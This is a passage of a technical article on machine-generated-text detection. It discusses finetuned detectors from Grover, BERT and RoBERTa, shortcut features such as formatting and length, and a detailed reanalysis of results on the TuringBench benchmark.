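Predictability is not a dependable signal on newer test sets. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) scored 2,000 human and 2,000 machine texts with several Falcon, GPT-Neo and Llama models. Even with the best of these models for each score, the AUC was only 0.54 for log-likelihood and 0.46 for one-model Fast-DetectGPT, so neither score worked on these texts with any model tested. The paper's own method uses the model's predictions twice, once with the full preceding text and once with only a single preceding token. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reached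 an AUC of 0.87 and caught 62% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 19% for Fast-DetectGPT.

Whether the scoring model should be instruction-tuned depends on the score. For the method in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, replacing Falcon-7B with Falcon-7B-Instruct shrank the gap between average machine and human scores from 4.50 to 3.13. But when Hans and colleagues instruction-tuned one of the two Falcon models in Binoculars step by step, detection improved almost continuously and was best with the fully tuned Falcon-7B-Instruct.

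## How does a finetuned detector work, and must it resemble the generator?

Log-likelihood, DetectGPT and Binoculars all use formulas that researchers wrote in advance. A finetuned detector instead learns from labelled examples how to score a text. The recipe in *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) is nearly the one that Zellers and colleagues used for Grover's detector in 2019:

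1. Take a pretrained language model and add a classification token to each text. This extra token stands for no word.
2. Run the text through the network, which computes a vector at every position (768 numbers in the smaller version of Google's model BERT). Keep only the vector at the classification token.
3. Pass that vector through a new linear layer. It computes two weighted sums of the numbers, a raw score $s_M$ for "machine" and a raw score $s_H$ for "human".

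The two raw scores then become probabilities by the same formula as a language model's raw token scores, at temperature 1. Raw scores of 2 for "machine" and −1 for "human", for example, give a machine probability of 0.95. At first the new layer's parameters are random, so the probabilities mean nothing. Training improves them by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gives to the correct label $y_i$ of each training text $x_i$:

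$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i\mid x_i)$$

A text whose correct label gets a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11 to the sum, one at 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one at 0.01 contributes 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most. After each batch of texts, the training program slightly adjusts the new layer and the whole pretrained network to lower the loss. Baidya and colleagues made one pass through their training texts, while Zellers and colleagues made five for BERT and ten for Grover and GPT-2.

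Read as a probability, the output can be badly wrong on texts unlike the training set. Baidya and colleagues trained Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3 on HC3, a collection of answers by people and by ChatGPT. They then tested it on ELI5, using answers from Reddit users and from the open model Mistral-7B. The detector gave the human answers an average machine probability of 0.85. Machine answers scored higher still, so the AUC was a fair 0.88, but accuracy was only 57%.

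### Left-to-right and bidirectional models

In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2 or Grover, the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "The rain fell all August", the vector for "rain" is the same whatever month follows. The classification token therefore has to come at the end, where its vector can depend on the whole text.

BERT is a bidirectional model trained to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides. Its vector for "rain" can therefore depend on "August" even when "August" comes later, and its classification token can stand at the front and still draw on the whole text. RoBERTa, from Facebook, has the same design but was trained on about ten times as much data. Neither model normally generates text.

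Grover was a better detector than BERT, which Zellers and colleagues called "possibly surprising." Bidirectional models such as BERT led the standard language-understanding leaderboards in 2019, so BERT had looked like the natural choice.

### The Grover experiment

Zellers and colleagues had in mind a platform with plenty of real news but few articles from any one adversary. They trained each detector on 10,000 labelled articles, half human and half machine-generated, and kept another 2,000 for validation and 8,000 for testing. The human articles were from April 2019, after Grover's own training text ended.

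In the unpaired test, the detector gets one article and has to label it as human or machine. In the paired test, it gets a human article and a machine article with the same metadata, and only has to give the machine article the higher machine probability. The paired test is easier because it needs no threshold. The table shows percent accuracy on articles generated by three sizes of Grover, where guessing gives 50%.

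| Detector | Unpaired, 1.5B | Unpaired, 355M | Unpaired, 124M | Paired, 1.5B | Paired, 355M | Paired, 124M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega (1.5B) | 92.0 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Grover-Large (355M) | 80.8 | 91.2 | 98.4 | 89.0 | 96.9 | 100.0 |
| BERT-Large (340M) | 73.1 | 75.9 | 97.5 | 84.1 | 91.5 | 99.9 |
| GPT-2 (355M) | 70.1 | 78.0 | 90.3 | 78.8 | 87.0 | 96.8 |
| Grover-Base (124M) | 70.1 | 80.0 | 89.2 | 77.5 | 88.2 | 95.7 |
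| BERT-Base (110M) | 67.2 | 76.6 | 84.1 | 80.0 | 89.5 | 96.2 |
| GPT-2 (124M) | 66.2 | 71.9 | 83.5 | 72.5 | 79.6 | 89.6 |
| FastText (11M) | 63.8 | 65.6 | 69.7 | 65.9 | 69.0 | 74.4 |

FastText, the weakest detector, classifies text by short word sequences and has no pretraining. For each pairing of detector and generator, Zellers and colleagues tried six top-p settings between 0.9 and 1 and reported the score for the setting that was hardest for the detector on the validation texts, so the scores are close to each detector's worst case.

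The headline comparison, 92.0% for Grover against 73.1% for BERT, is between models that differ in size as well as family, since Grover-Mega has more than four times as many parameters as BERT-Large. When both models have about 350 million parameters, Grover leads BERT by 7.7 points on the largest generator. Between the smallest models the lead is 2.9 points, and in the paired test BERT-Base beats Grover-Base against all three generators.

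Zellers and colleagues concluded that a detector needs an inductive bias similar to the generator's. Inductive bias is a model's built-in tendency to pick up some patterns more readily than others. On their project page, *Grover* (2019), they wrote that the generator is "most familiar with its own habits, quirks, and traits". They suspected that Grover was also best at detecting where top-p sampling had cut off unlikely tokens. They pointed to a similar result on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, where a GPT detector beat BERT-Base at distinguishing human text from the output of a finetuned GPT model.

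The GPT-2 results show that architecture alone can't explain Grover's lead. GPT-2 shares Grover's architecture and reads left to right, yet at 355M parameters it does worse than BERT-Large against the largest Grover. Grover's pretraining on news probably matters a lot. BERT also had some extra training on the same news collection, but only for 50,000 steps. When Grover-Mega detects Grover-Mega, the detector and generator are almost the same network, which will rarely be true in practice. The detector started from a snapshot of the model taken 100,000 training steps before the version that wrote the articles.

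In an essay for The Gradient, Zellers argued that researchers should have access to Grover's parameters, partly because the generator becomes a strong detector once finetuned. He added that Grover had detected GPT-2's news articles with 96% accuracy off the shelf.

### OpenAI's contrary result

Later in 2019, Solaiman and colleagues finetuned RoBERTa to detect GPT-2. Although RoBERTa has a different architecture and tokenizer, it identified text from the 1.5B model with about 95% accuracy. It consistently outperformed finetuned GPT-2 models of equal capacity. Solaiman and colleagues described this as "in part contrary" to the Grover findings and suggested that bidirectional models are more powerful for detection because they don't have to be designed to generate text.

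The 95% and Grover's 92% come from different tests, so the gap between them says little.

| | Zellers and colleagues | Solaiman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest generator | Grover, 1.5B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
| Texts | news, up to 1,024 tokens | web pages, 510 tokens |
| Generated texts for training | 5,000 | 250,000 per GPT-2 model in OpenAI's public dataset |
| Sampling | the hardest of six top-p settings | pure, top-k 40, and top-p from 0.8 to 1 |
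| Bidirectional detector | BERT | RoBERTa |
| Left-to-right detectors | Grover, GPT-2 | GPT-2 |

The two studies do conflict, though, for models of about 350 million parameters. Both compared a smaller relative of the 1.5B generator with a bidirectional model of similar size. Grover-Large outperformed BERT-Large in one study, but RoBERTa outperformed GPT-2 in the other.

A difference in subject matter is unlikely to explain this. Grover had the advantage of being pretrained on news and tested on news, but GPT-2 had the same kind of advantage in OpenAI's test and still did worse. The human texts in that test came from WebText, which GPT-2 was trained on.

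The amount of training data is a more plausible explanation. A detector trained on 5,000 examples relies heavily on its pretraining, and Grover was pretrained to predict articles in the same way as the generator. With far more examples, a detector can learn the generator's patterns from the texts. RoBERTa is also a stronger model than BERT. Baidya and colleagues trained both in the same way, and RoBERTa had a higher AUC in all four comparisons. Sampling may have contributed too, since OpenAI's detectors were very sensitive to it. But neither study varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so we can only guess how much each contributed. OpenAI also didn't report a comparison with a finetuned 1.5B GPT-2, the equivalent of Grover-Mega.

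In *Real or Fake?*, a third group, Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues (2019), reported results much like OpenAI's. They finetuned a RoBERTa-based detector on OpenAI's public dataset, and it reached 95.0% accuracy on top-k text from the 1.5B GPT-2 and 99.0% on text from pure sampling. On news text from their own generator, the bidirectional detector scored 94.1% and a left-to-right one 88.5%, although the bidirectional one had nearly twice as many parameters.

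More recent evidence comes from asking chatbots whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models judge 1,000 texts from each of the 15, along with 1,000 human texts. An earlier study of six models had reported that models were generally better at recognising their own text. Yuan and colleagues found no consistent pattern, with some models slightly better and others slightly worse when judging their own text. The choice of detector mattered far more. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged an F1 of 99.2% over all 15 generators, while Qwen2.5-72B averaged 2.5% because it called almost everything human. None of these models was finetuned for detection, so the results don't settle what happens with 5,000 labelled examples, but they count against the idea that a generator has some general ability to recognise its own writing.

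A finetuned detector, then, does not have to resemble the generator. A close resemblance probably helps when labelled examples are scarce.

### What labelled examples add

Bakhtin and colleagues also compared trained classifiers with the generator's own log-probability, in a deliberately difficult test. Each text was 160 tokens long, of which 120 to 140 were always human-written. The detector had to decide whether the remaining 20 to 40 were also human-written or came from a generator using top-k sampling with k = 10. The table gives accuracy in percent.

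| Detector | Books | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's log-probability | 57.1 | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| Linear classifier over single tokens | 59.8 | 58.6 | 56.3 |
| Left-to-right transformer classifier | 91.7 | 88.4 | 76.4 |

The transformer classifier's lead comes from the labelled examples, not from size, since it had 203 million parameters, the same as the generator. A sum of log-probabilities treats a token with probability 0.01 the same way wherever it occurs and whatever surrounds it, while a classifier can give weight to combinations, such as a phrase that returns too soon or a name that doesn't fit the opening paragraph. Such a combination may be typical of one generator even if each token is likely given the ones before it.

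However, the comparison puts log-probability at some disadvantage, because Bakhtin and colleagues computed it over all 160 tokens, and variation in the human-written part can obscure the signal from the rest.

Training also helps with short texts. On texts cut to 75 tokens, the trained detector in *SPADE* had an AUC of 98.2%, against 78.7% for both Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. A probability score needs many tokens to become reliable, whereas training directly widens the gap between human and machine-generated text. Solaiman and colleagues' RoBERTa detector passed 90% accuracy at about 100 tokens, or 70 English words. Training it on passages of random length, rather than one fixed length, considerably improved its results on short texts.

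### What a detector can learn by mistake

Any feature that separates the two sets of training texts will lower the cross-entropy loss, even if it is an accident of how the texts were collected and has nothing to do with authorship. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

A detector can use length as a shortcut. Chatbots tend to write longer answers than people, so a detector can score well by measuring length alone. To prevent this, Baidya and colleagues matched every human answer with a machine answer whose word count was within 20% of the human answer's. Topic can also be a shortcut, for example if the human texts are about sport and the machine texts are about medicine. Datasets such as HC3 guard against this by pairing human and machine answers to the same question.

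Formatting is harder to notice. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten collections of scientific texts and trained a logistic regression on 27 surface features, such as sentence length and comma frequency, none of which identifies individual words. It reached F1 scores between 0.833 and 0.997.

The highest scores were on three sets of abstracts from the preprint server arXiv. The human abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, while the machine abstracts were mostly single blocks of text. In one set, every human abstract contained a double space and only 2% of the machine abstracts did, so checking for a double space was enough to tell them apart with 99% accuracy.

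This shows that a shortcut exists in the data, but a given detector might not use it. To test this, Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written abstracts the line breaks and spacing of human ones without changing a word. As a control, they made a similar edit that imposed machine-style formatting, and subtracted its effect. Across the three sets, the human-style formatting reversed 42 to 58% of the correct decisions made by a RoBERTa detector released with HC3, and 23 to 35% of those made by OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. Before the edit, both detectors caught only roughly 30 to 50% of the machine texts, and those correct decisions may have been close to the decision threshold. Averaged over all the machine abstracts, the estimated probability that a text was machine-written fell by 0.20 to 0.27 for the HC3 detector and 0.12 to 0.14 for OpenAI's. It barely changed for RADAR, a detector trained against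 a paraphrasing model.

Removing the formatting differences before training raised average F1 from 0.33 to 0.65 for detectors trained on the affected sets and tested on other, clean sets.

Some surface differences reflect real differences in style. In two of the other sources, formatting revealed almost nothing about whether a text was human or machine-written, but human and machine abstracts differed in average word length. Even a real difference in style may appear only when a generator is used in a particular way. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists long-winded introductions, excessive synonyms and repetition among the signs of machine text, and finds that a less formal, more personal prompt can remove them.

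Bakhtin and colleagues had already run into the underlying problem in 2019, when their classifier rated blocks of random text as more human than real human writing. Swapping neighbouring words in a human text also pushed its score toward "human", although this made the text less probable under a language model. They concluded that the classifier had learned the regularities of generated text and treated everything else as human. It was also sensitive to edits only near the beginning and end of a passage, where the generated tokens had always been during training.

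*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with newer detectors. The features that were most useful on the training collection were also the most likely to fail on a different collection. A detector can therefore score almost perfectly on held-out texts from its own collection and still have learned little about machine writing in general.

### Choosing a base model

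Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the choice of base model makes little difference on texts like the training set and a large one elsewhere. Baidya and colleagues finetuned five bidirectional models, with these AUCs:

| Base model | HC3, tested on HC3 | HC3, tested on ELI5 | ELI5, tested on HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.966 |
| ELECTRA | 0.997 | 0.960 | 0.932 |
| DistilBERT | 0.997 | 0.958 | 0.931 |
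| BERT | 0.995 | 0.949 | 0.908 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.991 | 0.876 | 0.889 |

DistilBERT, a compressed BERT with 60% of its parameters, did slightly better than the original. DeBERTa-v3, the largest of the five, came last, but Baidya and colleagues had to train it with somewhat different settings for technical reasons, so the model itself may not be the cause. In *Mixture of Detectors* (2025), where the task was to name the company or model family behind a text, DeBERTa scored 92.7%, close to the 94.6% of ModernBERT, a newer bidirectional model.

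A base model's tokenizer can also determine which shortcuts a detector can use. Voznyuk and Grabovoy point out that some tokenizers discard extra spaces and line breaks before the network receives the text. A detector with such a tokenizer can't exploit the double spaces in the arXiv abstracts, and will look worse on that benchmark than a detector that can.

Large left-to-right models now compete with bidirectional ones as detectors. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (Jin, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2025) compared several detectors trained on the same Chinese texts. The Chinese versions of RoBERTa and BERT almost memorised the training set, with about 99% accuracy, but reached only 76.3% and 79.3% on the test set. FastText, the simple word-sequence classifier that came last in the Grover experiment, reached 83.5%. Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model from Alibaba, reached 95.9%. It has over 20 times as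 many parameters as the bidirectional models, and it was finetuned by a method that freezes the original parameters and trains only small added matrices. Its reading direction, size or finetuning method could therefore explain the result. A second model with the same architecture as Qwen, but with further training on reasoning problems, reached 92.9%, so architecture alone doesn't determine accuracy here either.

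Freezing the network may itself be important. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, finetuned Google's Gemma-2-2B on texts from 41 language models. The finetuned model's AUC was 99.8% on texts from the same collection but 85.6% on a separate test set. They then applied a sparse autoencoder to the original Gemma, without finetuning it, to break its internal vectors into thousands of features, most of them inactive on any given text. A logistic regression on those features had a slightly lower AUC on the original collection, 97.1%, but a higher one on the separate test set, 94.2%.

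When Dugan and colleagues applied the same method to the finetuned Gemma, the AUC on the separate test set was only 83.1%, so the simpler classifier was not the reason for the improvement. The original network already contained features that distinguish human from machine text fairly generally, and finetuning seems to have replaced some of that generality with a closer fit to the training collection.

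## What did TuringBench show about detectors on nineteen generators?

A detector can score almost perfectly on its own collection, so it is more useful to test it on text from generators it has not seen. A group at Pennsylvania State University ran two of the broadest early tests of this kind. For the 2020 test, Uchendu and colleagues took 1,066 news articles, mostly about politics, from CNN, the Washington Post and the New York Times. They gave the headlines to eight generators and asked each for 500 words.

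For detection, TuringBench paired each generator's articles with the human ones in a balanced set. The table gives F1 for four of the eight detectors tested.

| Generator | OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, off the shelf | Grover's detector, off the shelf | OpenAI's detector, tuned on the new texts | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-1 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
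| GPT-2 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Grover | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| XLM | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| XLNet | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| PPLM | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| FAIR | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The paper lists OpenAI's RoBERTa-based detector as "RoBERTa". The tuned version had further training on a fifth of the new texts, at most about 1,900 articles. The recurrent network, an older design that reads a text word by word, had no language-model pretraining and learned from the new articles.

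OpenAI's detector gave nearly every text the same label, though its average F1 of 0.65 could be mistaken for partial success. On a balanced set that pooled all eight generators, its precision was 0.495 and its recall 0.954. If that set held 100 human and 100 machine texts, the recall means that the detector found 95.4 of the 100 texts in the class it was looking for. The precision means that these were only 49.5% of the texts it gave that label, so it gave the label to about 193 of the 200.

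The label must have been "human". On another pooled set, where one text in nine was human, precision fell to 0.109, almost exactly that share. The detector therefore labelled about 97% of the machine texts human. Labelling every text human would have scored slightly higher, at 0.667.

Grover's detector had nearly the same F1 on the balanced pooled set, 0.66, but it made the opposite mistake. Its precision of 0.81 and recall of 0.56 imply that it caught about 87% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged about 44% of the human ones. With that recall, its F1 on the human class could not exceed 0.72, yet the table above shows 0.81 on Grover's text. The same error rates give an F1 of 0.75 on the machine class, which matches its average in the table. The paper doesn't say which class it used, but judging by this arithmetic, the two off-the-shelf columns probably report F1 for different classes.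 The gap between 0.65 and 0.75 may therefore not reflect a real difference between the detectors.

The tuned detector's success on GPT-2 seems to come mostly from the labelled examples in the new collection. With OpenAI's training data alone, the detector scored 0.64, and after tuning it did as well on XLM and GPT-1, which OpenAI's data did not include, as on GPT-2. Uchendu and colleagues instead attribute the success to training on GPT-2 text from both OpenAI and their own collection.

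The 2020 study also tested whether models could tell if two texts had the same author, and which of nine authors had written a text. The best network reached an F1 of 0.98 on the same-author question when half the pairs matched, and 0.79 when only one in nine did. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) averaged 0.90 at naming the author using simple counts of linguistic features, and beat every neural network. Most of these generators were easy to recognise by such quite crude measures. The most useful features included word count, full stops, words per sentence and the use of "a", "an" and "the". Those three words made up about 8% of the human text, 12% of GPT-2's and 0.6% of XLM's.

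### How the benchmark works

TuringBench followed in 2021 with about ten times as many articles. Uchendu and colleagues collected 130,000 news articles of 200 to 500 words and used the titles of 10,000 of them to prompt 19 generators, built from ten architectures. Most generators took one to three days to produce their 10,000 articles, but the two versions of PPLM took about 18 and 25 days.

This gave 200,000 texts, human ones included, of which 168,612 remained after cleaning. The cleaning removed several giveaways:

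- special tokens that some generators had left in their output;
- repeats of a word in immediate succession, which they reduced to one;
- words of more than 20 characters, because some generators would end a word with a long string of one letter;
- the word "CNN", which a few generators overused and which they deleted from every article.

TuringBench used 70% of its texts for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and kept all the articles written from one title in the same part, so a detector couldn't succeed by memorizing a story from training. It has 19 separate detection tests, each combining the human articles with one generator's. Detectors were trained on whole articles, but every test article was cut in half, partly to make the task harder and partly to imitate the mismatch between training data and real use.

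People did about as well as chance at identifying machine-written articles. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged 50 articles from each generator. When every article was machine-written but the workers didn't know it, they called 53.5% of the articles machine-written. When they had to pick the machine-written article from a pair, they were right 51.3% of the time.

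### What the scores compare

The table shows F1 for eight of the 19 generators. The PPLM generators are built on GPT-2 and a compressed version of it, and FAIR_wmt20 is the newer of the two FAIR models. Word counts are averages before halving. The human articles averaged 233 words.

| Generator | Words | Grover detector | GPT-2 detector | GLTR | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 118 | 0.555 | 0.421 | 0.450 | 0.785 | 0.784 |
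| GPT-3 | 130 | 0.575 | 0.529 | 0.348 | 0.794 | 0.521 |
| Grover base | 299 | 0.577 | 0.840 | 0.385 | 0.983 | 0.987 |
| Grover mega | 279 | 0.514 | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.968 | 0.942 |
| CTRL | 398 | 0.487 | 0.383 | 0.880 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| PPLM, compressed GPT-2 | 157 | 0.588 | 0.718 | 0.643 | 0.883 | 0.898 |
| PPLM, GPT-2 | 189 | 0.582 | 0.560 | 0.684 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| FAIR_wmt20 | 101 | 0.579 | 0.478 | 0.491 | 0.470 | 0.453 |
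| Average of all 19 | | 0.559 | 0.603 | 0.568 | 0.880 | 0.828 |

(The paper's text gives the average as 0.85 for both BERT and RoBERTa. That is the mean of the two column averages, and the columns themselves do average 0.880 and 0.828.)

BERT scored best, but the gap between averages near 0.6 and averages above 0.8 mostly reflects which detectors were trained on labelled examples from the target generator. Uchendu and colleagues retrained BERT and RoBERTa separately for each of the 19 generators, on roughly 12,000 labelled articles each time. The Grover and GPT-2 detectors are also finetuned classifiers, but they were used off the shelf on text from generators they mostly never saw in training. GLTR is the only zero-shot detector in the comparison.

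Two columns show this fairly clearly. The GPT-2 detector, a large RoBERTa that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 XL output, averages 0.60. The smaller RoBERTa in the last column, which was trained on the target generator's output, averages 0.83.

The paper doesn't specify how it computed F1, but the scores are probably averages over the two classes, human and machine. A detector that labeled every text human would average 0.333, close to the lowest of the 95 scores, 0.348, and the paper attributes its lowest scores to detectors labeling most texts human. If the scores are such averages, 0.6 is only slightly better than random guessing.

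GLTR's scores also depend on an arbitrary threshold. Uchendu and colleagues turned its colour bands into a rule that labels an article human if at least 10% of its words fall outside the scoring model's 1,000 most likely candidates. They used the smallest GPT-2 as the scoring model and applied the same 10% threshold to all 19 generators. The rule does well on CTRL, whose near-greedy sampling should leave few unlikely words, but on GPT-3 it labels almost every article human. So 10% is the wrong threshold for GPT-3, but a different one might have separated human and GPT-3 articles better.

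### The shortest texts

Some scores need explaining, most conspicuously those on FAIR_wmt20, where BERT and RoBERTa did worse than chance even after training on that generator's text. Uchendu and colleagues concluded that FAIR_wmt20 and GPT-3 produce the most human-like text in the collection, and observed that newer generators tended to be harder to detect.

Text length could be a more mundane explanation. BERT scores lowest, between 0.47 and 0.79, on exactly the six generators with the shortest texts: FAIR_wmt20, the four standard sizes of GPT-2, and GPT-3, with averages between 101 and 130 words. On the other 13 generators, whose texts average at least 157 words, BERT never scores below 0.88. However, a plot of F1 against length in the benchmark's paper showed no clear relation, except for RoBERTa.

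The halved test articles may be the reason. In training, a human article has about 233 words and a FAIR_wmt20 article about 101, so length is an excellent way to tell them apart. In the test, human articles have about 116 words, close to the length of a FAIR_wmt20 article in training, so a detector that relies on length would start calling them machine-written. Training a detector on halved articles would be an easy way to test this hypothesis. Short texts are also harder to classify, and a FAIR_wmt20 article has only about 50 words left after halving.

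Differences in writing quality explain the pattern less well. TuringBench includes a fifth GPT-2, GPT-2_PyTorch, which it lists at 344 million parameters, close to the 355 million of GPT-2 medium. The two models were run with different software. BERT scores 0.99 on the one whose texts average 179 words and 0.65 on the one whose texts average 121. If the paper's parameter counts are right, the models are nearly identical, so text length or the software's sampling method must account for most of that gap.

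Text length can't explain every low score. RoBERTa scores 0.58 on XLM, where BERT scores 0.9997, even though XLM's texts are long and have extremely long sentences. RoBERTa's training run may have failed, since the paper reports no tuning of the training settings.

### A GPT-2 detector that misses GPT-2

The GPT-2 detector has an F1 score of 0.42 on GPT-2 XL, the model whose output OpenAI trained it on, and 0.985 on GPT-1. Both tests use the same human articles, so the high score on GPT-1 means the detector rarely flags human articles by mistake. Its low score on GPT-2 XL must therefore come from missing machine texts. If the F1 is an average over both classes, 0.42 corresponds to catching about 9% of them. OpenAI had reported about 95% accuracy for the same kind of detector on the same model.

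Halving the articles probably accounts for part of this. It leaves GPT-2 XL's articles at about 59 words, and OpenAI's detector had needed about 70 to exceed 90% accuracy. But in the 2020 study, the GPT-2 articles weren't halved and averaged 199 words, and OpenAI's detector still classified nearly all of them as human. The heavy cleaning can't be the main cause either, because in 2020 the group reported removing only leftover special tokens.

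Both studies include a set-up in which GPT-2 writes news from a headline. OpenAI trained its detector on general web pages, so the subject matter was new to it. OpenAI's detectors were also very sensitive to sampling settings, which neither paper states. Sampling seems a more likely explanation than subject matter, but nobody can confirm that from the published figures without the settings.

Uchendu and colleagues note that the Grover and GPT-2 detectors underperform on the text they were trained to detect, and that no single detector does well on all the tests.

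### Grover's detector on GPT-2: 96% or 0.55?

Zellers and colleagues reported in a footnote that a Grover detector, trained only on Grover's articles, could detect news from the largest GPT-2 with 96% accuracy. Grover's detector gets an F1 of 0.55 on GPT-2 XL in TuringBench, and 0.70 on a smaller GPT-2 in the 2020 study. OpenAI's 2019 report cites early results from the Middlebury Institute in which the detector flagged only a small percentage of texts from GPT-2 models finetuned on extremist writing.

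These figures measure different things. According to the footnote, Grover can detect GPT-2's articles "as fake with 96% accuracy", which may count only the machine articles. If so, a detector could score 96% while also flagging many human articles. Grover's detector in the 2020 study seems similar, since it caught 87% of machine texts but also flagged 44% of human ones. The footnote also omits the size of the Grover detector, while TuringBench used the 355M version.

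In TuringBench, Grover's detector scored between 0.49 and 0.59 on all 19 generators, which is about chance. It scored 0.58, 0.54 and 0.51 on the three sizes of Grover itself, although Zellers and colleagues had measured accuracies between 81% and 98% for a detector of the same size on those three generators. Whatever went wrong in TuringBench affected Grover's own articles as much as the other generators' articles, so the 0.55 wasn't a failure to transfer from Grover to GPT-2.

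The public Grover detector's small training set can explain a few lost points, but not a drop to chance. According to the 2020 study, the detector had only 5,000 training examples, and its makers had not released an improved version trained on 100,000. But the detectors in the original Grover experiment also learned from just 5,000 generated articles, and the best of them reached 92%. The public detector had also scored 0.81 on Grover's articles in 2020.

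Halving and cleaning are more likely explanations, because both were new in 2021. A formatting mistake could also explain why the scores vary so little, since Grover expects each part of an article to be enclosed in its own special markers, but this is a guess. The *Grover* project page had warned that the detector's performance "might degrade in practice".

The 2020 result is probably the most informative of the four about whether Grover's detector works on GPT-2, despite the doubt about its F1. It comes from ordinary articles, and the false alarms are visible.

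### Later detectors on the same texts

Other researchers have since run newer detectors on TuringBench, and their results help explain the anomalies. *GPT-who* (Venkatraman, Uchendu and Lee, 2023) builds on the psycholinguistic idea that people spread information evenly over what they say. It measures the surprisal of each token, the negative logarithm of its probability under GPT-2 XL. It then computes the average, the variance and the size of the jumps between neighbouring tokens, and adds the surprisals from the most even and least even stretches of 20 tokens. A logistic regression learns to classify texts from the resulting 44 numbers. Human text was less even than machine text, contrary to what the theory might suggest, perhaps because GPT-2's probabilities don't match a person's expectations well.

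The F1 scores also cover several other methods. GPTZero here is an open-source version of a popular detector, and the stylometric detector is an older method that learns from features of writing style.

| Generator | DetectGPT | GPTZero | Stylometric | BERT | GPT-who |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Grover mega | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
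| CTRL | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| PPLM, GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| FAIR_wmt20 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A detector can score 0.67 on a balanced set by labeling every text machine-written. DetectGPT's score on CTRL, which looks slightly better than its scores elsewhere, is also 0.67. The same score appears four times in DetectGPT's column and three times in GPTZero's, so these results may not be successes.

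GPT-who and GLTR both use only token probabilities from a GPT-2 model. GLTR, with its fixed rule, averages 0.57, while GPT-who, with labelled examples, averages 0.88. The labels don't explain the whole difference, because GPT-who also uses a bigger scoring model and richer features. Without the two 20-token stretches, it averages only 0.65. Still, GPT-2's probabilities evidently carry enough information to detect most of these generators, including GPT-3, once a classifier is fitted to them.

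The FAIR_wmt20 row is more surprising. GPT-who, a logistic regression on 44 numbers, separates those texts from human ones perfectly, while BERT fails. GPT-who's features don't include text length, and it beats BERT on all six generators with short texts, as one would expect if relying on length had hurt BERT's accuracy. The perfect score looks a little lucky, because it drops to 0.88 or 0.89 with stretches of 15 or 30 tokens instead of 20. Even so, this result contradicts the claim that FAIR_wmt20 writes the most human-like text in the benchmark.

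Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DeTeCtive*, pooled all 19 generators into one test. Their method treats each generator as an author with its own style. It trains a network to place texts by the same author close together, then labels a new text by its nearest neighbours. They report average recall, the mean of a detector's accuracy on human texts and its accuracy on machine texts, so guessing gives 50%. Their method reached 99.7%, and an ordinary RoBERTa classifier trained on the pooled data reached 99.6%. They describe the benchmark as comparatively easy.

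The ordinary RoBERTa classifier's average recall of 99.6% means it missed at most 0.8% of the machine texts. FAIR_wmt20 supplies about 5% of those texts, so even if every miss was a FAIR_wmt20 article, the classifier caught at least 84% of that generator's articles. A finetuned RoBERTa can therefore recognise FAIR_wmt20. Its score of 0.45 in 2021 came from something in that test, most likely the halving of articles. The pooled test probably used whole articles, as the benchmark's authorship task does, but the pooled classifier had far more training data, which could also explain the difference.

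The zero-shot detector in the same comparison, Binoculars, had an average recall of 51.2%, hardly better than guessing. Its F1 of 10% is uninformative because only about 5% of the pooled texts are human, and if "human" is the class to find, labelling every text human also gives an F1 of 10%. Binoculars did much better on the English-only test of M4, a multilingual collection with text from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and others, where its average recall was 89.9%, slightly above RoBERTa's 88.7%. Its developers set its threshold on text from newer models, so text from 2019 and 2020 falls outside what they prepared it for.

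Identifying which generator wrote a text remains much harder than detecting that a machine wrote it. In TuringBench's authorship task, with 20 possible authors, RoBERTa had an F1 of 0.81 in 2021. Three years later, the method of Guo and colleagues raised this only to 0.83.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4 as detectors

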